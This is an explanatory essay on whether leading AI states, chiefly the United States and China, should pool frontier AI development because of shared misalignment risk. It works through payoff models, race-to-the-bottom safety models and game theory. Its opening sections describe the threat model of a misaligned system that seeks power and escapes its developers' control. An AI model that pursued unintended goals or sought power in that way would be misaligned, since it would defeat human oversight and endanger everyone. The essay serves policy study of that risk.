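# Shared misalignment risk as a reason for leading AI states to pool development

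## What is the argument for pooling under shared risk?

Shared misalignment risk is the danger that an advanced AI system escapes its developers' control and ruins every state, including the one that built it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), was among the early writers on AI policy to ask whether this danger gives the leading state a selfish reason to build the technology jointly with its competitors instead of trying to finish first alone.

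The leader is the state ahead in AI capability, and the rival is the state close enough behind to race it. The usual example is the United States and China. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, treats them as the main contenders. President Donald Trump insists that America is "leading China, and all others", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). A rival can race but may not want to, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. The rival could also overtake the leader.

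Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and cannot correct. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain that developers may specify the wrong goal, or specify the right one but produce a system that learns a slightly different goal. A sufficiently capable system might then seek power, because power is useful for many goals. Catastrophe here means a loss of human control over advanced AI that ruins both the leading state and its rivals. The main concern is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work.

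If the leading state develops AI alone, it and its rival race to finish first. Each then has a motive to spend less time or effort on safety than it would without a competitor.

### What counts as pooling

Under pooling, the leader and its rival replace their separate frontier projects with one that they jointly own and control. The merger covers only the most capable systems, so hospitals and banks in both countries could still build narrower tools. Both states have to end their separate frontier projects. If the leader sends scientists to an international laboratory but continues a stronger project at home, it has not pooled anything that matters. Joint control means that neither government can train, deploy or copy the system on its own authority.

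Several milder or stricter arrangements are also called cooperation. States can share research on how to make systems controllable while each keeps building at its own speed. Pacing slows capability development so that safety work can keep up, but the projects remain separate and each state keeps what it makes. A moratorium is an agreed halt to the development of superintelligence, so there is no joint product to own. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a prohibition of this kind until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and the public strongly supports it (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026).

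A project that includes the leader's allies but not its rival doesn't meet the definition of pooling, even though several states would own and control it. Katzke and Futerman describe such a project as the main alternative to a settlement that includes China. In their example, a coalition of democracies builds superintelligence first and uses the advantage to protect liberal democracy. China would still have its own project and the same motive to hurry. The coalition's extra computing power and talent might lengthen the lead and leave more time for safety work, or might frighten China into racing harder, but two projects would still be racing. A merger counts as pooling if it includes the leader's closest competitor, whether or not the two states are allies. If America's closest competitor were Britain, merging the American and British projects would be pooling in the full sense.

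### The five premises

The argument that a leader should pool for its own sake has five premises:

1. Catastrophe would strike the leader as well as the rival.
2. Racing makes catastrophe likelier.
3. A joint project would make catastrophe less likely than a race does.
4. That reduction in risk is worth more to the leader than what it gives up.
5. No cheaper course gives the same reduction.

Under Premise 1, misalignment differs from most of what states fear in each other's arsenals because it threatens the developer as well as its rivals. Roussel and colleagues call uncontrolled superintelligence a "public cost" for this reason. Katzke and Futerman derive the premise from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. These people believe that superintelligence would overpower the strongest militaries on Earth. If so, a state that lost control of such a system would have no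 defence against it either. That inference seems right, but if AI turns out to be less decisive, an accident with it might stay local, and a leader could reasonably accept the risk. A shared danger also may not deter states from racing. The behaviour of past rivals and the American and Chinese talks of 2026 bear on whether it does.

Premise 2 depends on whether a race makes developers cut corners on safety. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that rivalry pushes companies and countries to do so, and that this is already visible among companies. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long, uncertain period before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks), when states misjudge each other's capabilities. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more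 stable. Brundage could accept this and still hold that rivalry weakens safety work. If both are right, the two dangers would be reasons for conflicting policies.

Premise 3 compares the chance of catastrophe if the states race (the race risk) with the chance if they pool (the joint risk). Ending the race removes one source of danger, but a joint project might bring others, such as divided command or bad management. The question is therefore whether a joint project would be safer than the leader's own.

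A leading state could accept all of this and still refuse to pool, because premise 4 concerns what it must give up to reduce the risk. Katzke and Futerman give an example. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States abstains, and it considers Chinese military dominance no better than human extinction. Building then carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and abstaining a 20% chance, so a government that cares only about national survival would build, even though doing so endangers everyone. The example leaves out pooling, which would change the 20% figure because China would no longer be building separately. But it shows that shared danger alone is not a sufficient reason to pool. The leading state must also judge whether a share of a joint project is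 worth more than trying to win alone, which depends on how hard it believes alignment is.

Premise 5 gets the least attention and may be the weakest. Katzke and Futerman accept something close to premises 1 and 2 and conclude in favour of mutual restraint with verification. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's self-interest. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to pursue both unilateral and cooperative safety measures and to avoid provoking a race. None of them argues mainly for a merged project. The first two premises are reasons to do something about the race, but only the fifth supports pooling in particular. It depends on whether the leader could reduce the risk without pooling.

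### Bostrom and the OpenAI charter

The section on collaboration in Bostrom's book makes most of these points. He says a race dynamic exists when one project fears that another will overtake it, even if the fear is mistaken. For example, he writes that the Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly if they had not wrongly believed that Germany was close to having one. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the section, lists the benefits he expected from collaboration: more safety, slower progress, less damage from conflict, more exchange of ideas about safety, and a fairer distribution of the results.

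Bostrom makes two points about a leader's self-interest. The first is that people get less from each additional unit of wealth, so a secure share of an enormous gain may be worth nearly as much to them as the whole. This supports premise 4, though less so where the parties care about rank, as great powers tend to. The second is that early on, when nobody knows who will finish first, every party can see the appeal of a guaranteed share. As the finish approaches, the frontrunner learns that it is ahead and has less reason to join. Bostrom also warns that an international project might need an almost unattainable level of security.

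*Superintelligence 28* also includes objections. Commenting on the same section, Brundage doubted that safety and capability trade off as neatly as Bostrom's simple race model implies, since customers may reward careful firms and some safety work may improve the product. He added that a highly secretive international effort makes less sense if building AI is a long, incremental process. The guide also notes that a developer who spends nothing on safety is racing to control a world that will be worth nothing, and would often prefer a smaller chance of winning something valuable. So the shared danger already restrains corner-cutting to some degree without any agreement, and the case for pooling depends on that restraint being too weak.

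Four years after the book, OpenAI's charter included a version of the same idea for firms instead of states. The company said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". *Planning for AGI and beyond* later described the clause as a commitment to assist other organisations instead of racing them.

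The reasoning in the charter matches premises 2 and 3: a competitor that drops out relieves the pressure to hurry. But the terms are quite different from pooling between states, because the firm that is behind gives up its project and is promised no ownership or control in return. A company with a mission to benefit humanity can say that someone else's success fulfils it, as the charter does. A government responsible for national security would find that much harder. OpenAI's commitment may not have lasted. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April of that year, contains no such clause, and mentions only that the company expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts before proceeding further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, read the omission as the end of the promise to step aside.

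### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Much of the disagreement over whether rival states could cooperate at all comes down to which of two games they are playing.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) traces the thought experiment to the institute's own work in the 1950s, with two captured partners in crime who must each choose between silence and betrayal without being able to talk. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, applies the structure to building nuclear weapons. Building costs 1. A state that gets there first takes 2 from the other. If both build, they face a standoff and each has spent 1 for nothing. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

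| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **Leader builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If the rival refrains, the leader gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. If the rival builds, the leader loses 1 by building and 2 by refraining. Building is better in both cases, and the rival reasons the same way, so both build and each loses 1. If both had refrained, each would have got 0.

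In a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, and to defect if it does not. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can catch only a hare alone, and a hunter who waits for an absent partner goes hungry. Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence has this form. Their illustrative table works only if one reads the column player's payoff first; with the order turned round, so that the leader's comes first, it looks like this:

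| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader cooperates** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Leader defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state now does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and defecting if the other defects. With these numbers, the leader should cooperate if it thinks the chance that the rival will do so is above one in nine. The threshold is that low because the payoff of 10 for mutual cooperation is generous. If the payoff were 3, the game would still be a stag hunt, but the leader would need to think the rival more likely than not to cooperate.

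Premise 1 can turn the first game into the second. If building by either state, or by both, also brings each of them an expected loss of 2 from catastrophe, the payoffs in the weapons table change. Building alone now yields 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than the 0 from mutual restraint, so a leader that trusts its rival to hold back does the same. Against a rival that builds, refraining yields −4 and building −3, so a leader without that trust builds as well. The game changes only if the expected loss is greater than 1, which is what a state gains by building alone. With an expected loss of 0.5, for example, building alone would still yield more than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would remain. Two governments with the same weapons and rivals could therefore be in different games because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

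This helps to explain why published models reach such different conclusions. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Abraham, Kavner and Moon put the same game in the title of their RAND report, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, although Roussel and colleagues credit them with a model that allows for both. Roussel and colleagues' own model can produce a forced race, a trust game or a stable mutual pause, depending largely on how bad states think uncontrolled superintelligence would be and how far ahead the leader is.

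In the weapons table, and in the restraint that Katzke and Futerman recommend, cooperation means holding back. States that pool development still build, so the top-left cell would contain each state's share of a joint success, discounted for the shared risk. Pooling can therefore be more attractive than a halt. It can also make betrayal more dangerous, because a state that leaves takes with it whatever its scientists learned in the common laboratory.

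## When is a share of a joint project worth more than trying to win alone?

Premise 4 holds only if pooling has a higher expected payoff for the leader than going alone. The comparison below is an original illustration, not a published model, although its formula for racing has the same form as Roussel and colleagues' payoff function.

### The two payoffs

All values are the leader's own, on a scale where winning alone safely is worth 1 and a halt by both sides is worth 0. The race risk is r and the joint risk is j. The winning chance, q, is the probability that the leader finishes first in a race. A safe win by the rival is worth m, which is negative if defeat leaves the leader worse off than a halt would. Catastrophe is worth −D, whichever state's system causes it.

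If the leader goes alone, the race ends safely with probability 1 − r, and the leader gets 1 if it has won and m if it has lost. With probability r, it loses D. So:

Going alone = (1 − r)(q + (1 − q)m) − rD

If the two states pool, the joint project succeeds safely with probability 1 − j, and the leader gets s, the value to it of its share. With probability j, it again loses D:

Pooling = (1 − j)s − jD

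The share s measures how much the leader values its part of the project, not the fraction it owns. A government that mainly wants growth and new medicines might value half-ownership at 0.9, while one that mainly wants to be ahead of its rival might value it at 0.2.

The break-even share is the value of s at which the two payoffs are equal:

Break-even share = [(1 − r)(q + (1 − q)m) − (r − j)D] / (1 − j)

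The harm from a catastrophe, D, appears only in the term (r − j)D, where r − j is the amount of risk that pooling removes. If a joint project is as dangerous as a race, that term is zero, and the leader has no safety reason to pool, however terrible a catastrophe would be.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models a race where the follower receives a fraction S of the prize. Leader and follower suffer the same loss in a catastrophe, so that loss cancels out when a racer compares finishing first with finishing second. Finishing first is better only if the prize is worth more than I / ((1 − 2S)π), where I is the cost of building and π is the chance that the system is safe. As S approaches one half, this threshold rises without limit, and nobody gains by finishing first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds a level of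 prize-sharing that removes the winner-takes-all incentive. The racers in these models keep separate projects rather than pooling development, but the results suggest that sharing the prize can weaken an incentive to race that shared danger does not remove.

### A worked case

Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning (q = 0.8), it gets nothing if the rival wins (m = 0), catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (D = 1), and a race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe (r = 0.20). Going alone is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.44.

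If pooling brings no safety gain (j = 0.20), the leader needs a share of 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 is also 0.44. If pooling halves the risk (j = 0.10), a share of 0.6 is enough, because 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.44. The leader would accept a share a quarter smaller in return for cutting the risk by ten percentage points.

A state's lead also affects the share it would accept. With the risk still halved, a state with an even chance of winning would settle for a share of 0.33, while one certain to win would want 0.78. This fits Bostrom's observation that a frontrunner loses interest in sharing once it knows it is ahead. But even a state certain to win should accept less than the whole prize, since it could still lose control of what it builds.

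These inputs are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. The value of r depends on how hard alignment is, and j may not be lower than r.

### Why fear can favour a halt

Many people think the harm of a catastrophe would far exceed the benefit of victory. If D is 9 and the other numbers stay the same, going alone is worth 0.64 − 1.8 = −1.16. Pooling with the halved risk is worth 0.9s − 0.9, which is −0.9 even when s is 0, so any share is better than going alone. But a halt by both sides is worth 0, which is better than pooling with any share below 1.

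The table shows how the shares change as D rises, with j at 0.10:

| Catastrophe cost (D) | Value of going alone | Share needed to match racing | Share needed to match a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 3.2 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 5 | −0.36 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 9 | −1.16 | any | 1.00 |

Pooling is the leader's best choice only if its share is above both figures in the row. The minimum share falls from 0.60 to 0.36 as D rises to 3.2, and then climbs again. Pooling is therefore easiest to justify to a government that is moderately afraid, because one with little fear races unless its share is large, and a very frightened one wants nobody to build.

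States that pool development still build the system, so greater fear of losing control strengthens the case for a joint project over a riskier race, but also the case for not building at all. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* finds that if each side trusts the other to hold back, neither wants to build once the risk of losing control exceeds 1/(1 + D). That threshold is 50% if D is 1, 10% if D is 9 and 1% if D is 99. It also applies to a joint project. If the project's risk, j, is above the threshold, even the whole prize would not be worth the risk. Root also finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

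A much safer joint project would change this. If pooling cut the risk to 1%, a share of 0.09 would match the value of a halt even with D at 9. If the rival would join a joint project but would never stop building, a halt and its payoff of 0 are unavailable, and at D = 9 the leader should accept any share on offer.

The value of 0 assumes that a halt leaves everyone where they are. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause still ends with one state winning, but with maximum safety. In the worked case, such a pause would be worth 0.8 to the leader, more than any share below 1 would be. Maximum safety is a generous assumption, since a pause might not remove all the risk, but if it holds, a leader confident of staying ahead could prefer a slow, safe race to either pooling or a permanent halt.

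### What a sole win is worth

So far a safe win has been worth 1 by definition, and the case for going alone depends on that unit standing for something very large. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this case before criticising it. The argument is that AGI would let a state automate most or all labour. Large groups of AI systems working together would then speed up its research and industry, and a big enough technological and economic lead would become a military one. At the extreme, the state would have what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world completely. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, could make the lead grow very fast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose forecast *Situational Awareness* (2024) reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, wrote that "being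 months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind".

Rendall and colleagues suggest that superintelligence might neutralise an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that a winner could use its advantage to stop all other AI programmes by force, which would make its position permanent. If that is right, coming second might have no value, or even negative value.

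Building superintelligence first may not let a state dominate its rivals. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. It must then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.

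Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum focus on how large a lead a state needs to win. They imagine AI development as a series of capability levels. A state at level 30 could perhaps dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, whereas people who favour racing seem to assume that at some level a state dominates everyone one level below. Winning would then require a large lead, which is hard to keep because copying is easier than inventing, and in 2025 companies could not stop a determined state from stealing their models. A rival that expected to fall far behind could also sabotage or bomb data centres.

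An intelligence explosion might still give one state a wide lead before its rival could react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that very rapid, incautious development also makes loss of control more likely, in which case no state has the advantage. The scenarios with the largest prize therefore tend to carry the highest risk from racing, so a leader can't combine the large prize of one scenario with the low risk of another.

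They summarise their argument in a series of payoff tables, where the numbers are meant to show only the order of the outcomes:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race while the other holds back | Both race | Hold back while the other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
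| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A sceptic about cooperation could accept everything Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say about decisive advantage and still race. In the third row, racing is as good as holding back if the opponent holds back, and better if the opponent races. The game becomes a stag hunt only in the last row, where they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5.

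In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) question the value of winning more broadly. They argue that the competition has no finish line, so a state that is ahead has only a temporary lead unless it permanently disables its competitor. A leader's advances also spread to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson also do not expect lasting commercial dominance, since AI products show few of the network effects that keep customers with a market leader.

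Some of this is convincing for AI at roughly its present level. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* likewise argues that neither America nor China can achieve true technological dominance. But a lead can still be valuable in a race with no clear endpoint. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* accepts that there is none and argues that even very short-term differences in capability could have long-term consequences. Arbel and Tokson themselves mention that a few countries have kept their leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking equipment for decades, though they think AI knowledge spreads more easily. They also concede that the strategic advantages of superintelligence are "potentially enormous". They object that building it before solving alignment would be reckless, but this objection is about r rather than the size of the prize.

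Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, asks whether there is a prize at all. She separates the fact that people are racing from the claim that racing best serves their own interests. Chess champions can play chess as hard as they like, but they are making a mistake if the only prizes are for checkers. Her main analogy is several cities that each hurry to pull a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city has a poor reason to join in if its only reason is that other cities are doing it.

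Grace's doubt is also about r in the formula. If q is 0.8 and m is 0, the leader prefers a mutual halt to a race once r exceeds 44% when D is 1, or about 8% when D is 9. So whether the leader is in a real race depends on its beliefs about alignment and catastrophe. The Trojan horse image is misleading in one respect, because a city that leaves its horse outside is safe from the soldiers in it, whereas a misaligned superintelligence built by the rival would ruin the leader too. Refusing to build protects the leader only if the rival also refuses or builds safely.

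### How a smaller prize changes the share

Suppose the sceptics are right and a sole win is worth half as much as the leader thought, while catastrophe is as bad as before. D, the harm from catastrophe relative to the value of winning, then doubles from 1 to 2. In the worked case, where the risk is halved, the break-even share falls from 0.60 to 0.49, and the prize being shared is also smaller.

This works only if catastrophe stays as bad while the prize shrinks. If AI is less powerful than expected, both might shrink together, and then D and the break-even share would not change. But a system might be powerful enough to ruin both states and still give its owner little advantage over a rival with a system almost as good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe roughly this kind of world in their argument about capability levels, and it is where doubts about winning most strengthen the case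 for pooling.

The break-even share rises if defeat is less bad, because going alone is then less of a gamble. If the leader gets 0.5 when the rival wins safely, the share is 0.69. If defeat is as bad as victory is good (m = −1, as in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*), it falls to 0.42. By this arithmetic, a hawk who thinks Chinese victory would be a disaster should accept a smaller share than a dove would, because pooling removes the 20% chance of losing. But the hawk must also believe that the rival will keep to the deal, and hawks seldom believe that.

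Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller winner's advantage makes a moratorium easier to sustain. In their model, a state that pauses may be overtaken, so pausing is safer when losing does less harm. But a state that pools has no separate rival to lose to, so a smaller winner's advantage only makes trying to win alone more attractive.

But whatever makes defeat milder may also make a share more valuable. Medicines and cheap energy, for example, could reach everyone, whoever invents them. Suppose a partner in a joint project and a state that loses the race but avoids catastrophe would both get all the benefits of AI except dominance, so that s and m are equal. With the other numbers unchanged, pooling beats going alone if those common benefits make up at least 73% of the value of a sole win, so the decision depends on how much the leader values dominance for its own sake.

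### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the leading state as one person with fixed aims, but the people who decide to race may not be the ones who bear the risks. Roussel and colleagues observe that American presidential elections come every four years, so a governing party may put staying in power ahead of the country's long-term interest. A president who agreed to pool development would immediately be accused of surrender, while the benefit might come under a successor. Companies also have their own interests, and according to Rendall and colleagues, much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry. They compare this lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in rivalry exaggerated foreign threats.

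Domestic politics also affects what a safe win is worth. Katzke and Futerman count damage to liberal democracy among the main dangers of a race, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* makes the same point about any group that controls such a system, because ordinary checks and balances could not restrain it. A victory that ends in a coup might be worth 1 to the people who carry it out and much less than 0 to everyone else. Joint control could make a coup harder, because a foreign partner would have to agree to how the system is used, but it could also help two governments entrench themselves against their own citizens.

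Some things states want from victory can't be divided. Two governments can split computing power or revenue, but it's hard to see how they could split a political system. If the leader wants its own form of government to prevail, it may place almost no value on a project that gives an authoritarian rival a veto. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could revive the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. In the formula, fear of defeat lowers the break-even share, which should make such officials keen to pool. But if they see sharing power with the rival as a kind of defeat, they will refuse, because s is then low or negative as well.

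Leaders may also have a personal stake. A commenter on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that superintelligence built soon could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. For an old and selfish ruler, a halt would be worth much less than 0, and catastrophe might seem little worse than dying of old age. The author replies that most government decision-makers aren't yet thinking about life extension. If they start to, a halt will become harder to agree on. Agreement to pool would be less affected, since a joint project could deliver the same treatments, though an impatient ruler would want it to move faster.

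## Does a race make developers cut corners on safety?

The payoff comparison treated the race risk, r, as a number for the leader to guess. According to premise 2, racing raises r because competition makes developers cut corners. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a central assumption of their case against racing. They cite earlier arguments for it, including Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), a formal model that later papers extend.

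### A model of corner-cutting

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the AI succeeds equals the winning team's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. So a team that chooses a safety level of 0.7 lowers its score by 0.7 and still has a 30% chance of causing a disaster if it wins.

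A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, a disaster in this model hits all competitors equally, so premise 1 is one of the model's assumptions.

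Enmity compares two losses: what a state loses if its rival wins safely, and what it loses in a catastrophe. On the scale used for the payoff comparison:

e = (1 − m) / (1 + D)

Enmity is 0.5 in the worked case, where defeat is worth 0 and catastrophe −1. It is 1 for the hawk who thinks defeat is as bad as catastrophe, and 0.1 if D is 9 and defeat is still worth 0.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader's capability is 0.8, the rival's is 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. To overtake, the rival must choose a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.6, the rival can win only by going below 0.3, for a payoff of just under 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.3, because the leader succeeds 60% of the time and that success is worth 0.5 to the rival. So the rival has no reason to cut safety further. If the leader chose 0.7, though, the rival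 would do better by overtaking. The leader therefore settles at 0.6, wins, and has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. With no competitor, it would have chosen total safety.

More generally, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity still at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 means an 80% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.5 removes the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, perhaps because nobody knows which approach to AI will work. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, then raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of another team is worth e times the team's own safety level. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss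 balance at a safety level of µ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams cut safety the most. In both cases, safety is capped at 1.

Putting numbers into their formulas gives the following probabilities of disaster, averaged over the teams' possible capabilities. The maximum capability, µ, is 1 except in the last row.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
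|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Risk falls when there is less enmity between teams. It also falls when skill counts for more (a higher µ), because skimping on precautions then gives a smaller advantage. Extra teams usually increase the risk, but they can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, since the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they are or how close their rivals are, because knowing either gives them reasons to skimp on precautions.

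"Racing to the Precipice" concludes that the most useful way to change the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge, and it lists joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. In its model, a single remaining team has no rivals, so it chooses total safety and the risk falls to zero. This is optimistic about a joint project, because it assumes that enough care always works.

### What the model implies for the leader

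With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities known to both, the model gives a race risk of 42%, about twice the figure in the worked case. If pooling still halves the risk, the leader's break-even share drops from 0.60 to about 0.33. Corner-cutting on this scale would make pooling attractive even to a leader that cares a good deal about winning.

The model also shows that states race more carefully the more they fear a catastrophe. When D rises from 1 to 9, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and if the teams can see each other's capabilities, the risk falls from 42% to 10%. But the expected loss, r times D, still roughly doubles, from 0.42 to 0.87, because the harm grows ninefold while the risk falls only about fourfold.

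Secrecy makes this restraint much weaker. If each side knows only its own capability, the same rise in D only lowers the risk from 56% to 39%. Stronger teams spend nearly all their extra capability on safety, so scores end up close together and a team can overtake many possible opponents by cutting safety slightly. Two frightened governments that hide their progress from each other could therefore run a far more dangerous race than two that don't.

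These percentages depend on the model's simplifying assumptions, so they aren't forecasts. In the model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by exactly one unit, no team can wait or drop out, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that skipping precautions makes a team faster, and then work out how many precautions competing teams would skip. Brundage's objection to Bostrom's race model, that some safety work improves the product, applies here too. If most safety work improves the product, a race could even encourage it.

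### Leads, luck and secrecy

In *Racing to the precipice*, a longer lead always makes the leader more careful. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) get a different result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* by letting states wait. In their model, two states each have a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which may rise from one period to the next. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risking a disaster, so a state that expects to reach that level first has a reason to wait.

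A laggard at level 1 facing a leader at level 2 holds back if it doesn't much mind losing, or if its technology is too weak to win with. In that case, the danger grows only if the laggard catches up. If enmity is high and its technology has a fair chance of working, the laggard may gamble on something it barely understands. The leader may then deploy early too, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In that situation, the world becomes safer when the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance with less risk. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace in which runners far behind give up, while those a little less far behind can win only by cutting a corner.

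So a leader can't assume that a longer lead will lower r. American restrictions on chip exports to China, for example, might persuade China to stop competing if it is a mild rival, but push it to take more risks if it is a bitter and fairly capable one. Stafford and colleagues also look only at the least dangerous equilibrium when their model has several, and real rivals may fail to reach it.

In *Racing to the precipice*, the highest score always wins, so luck in research plays no role. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* through a parameter they call decisiveness, the degree to which better performance translates into victory. A state whose performance is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins half the time if decisiveness is 0, 73% of the time if it is 5, and 88% of the time if it is 10. More decisive races are usually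 more dangerous because a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

They suggest that decisiveness rises as a technology nears completion, and use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long the work would take, and spending rose sharply. It later tested the bomb despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The test isn't clear evidence of cutting corners, because the project's scientists had first calculated that ignition was improbable. But the general pattern is plausible for AI as well. Decisiveness could be modest while nobody knows what will work, and climb once developers are confident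 that a little more speed will decide the outcome.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualify the finding that knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they discover a wide gap, but both cut safety sharply if the gap is narrow. In their simulation with enmity at 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Openness between America and China might therefore reduce the risk early in a race but increase it near the end.

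Secrecy can also make a leader think it is losing. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged the belief. In 1961, Washington learned that the Soviets had only 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the American build-up as a risky strategy that better information might have prevented. The comparison with AI safety is imperfect, because a state can build many missiles without building them carelessly. But the same mistake would matter in an AI race, because a leader that believes it is behind has the same reasons to gamble as a developer that really is behind.

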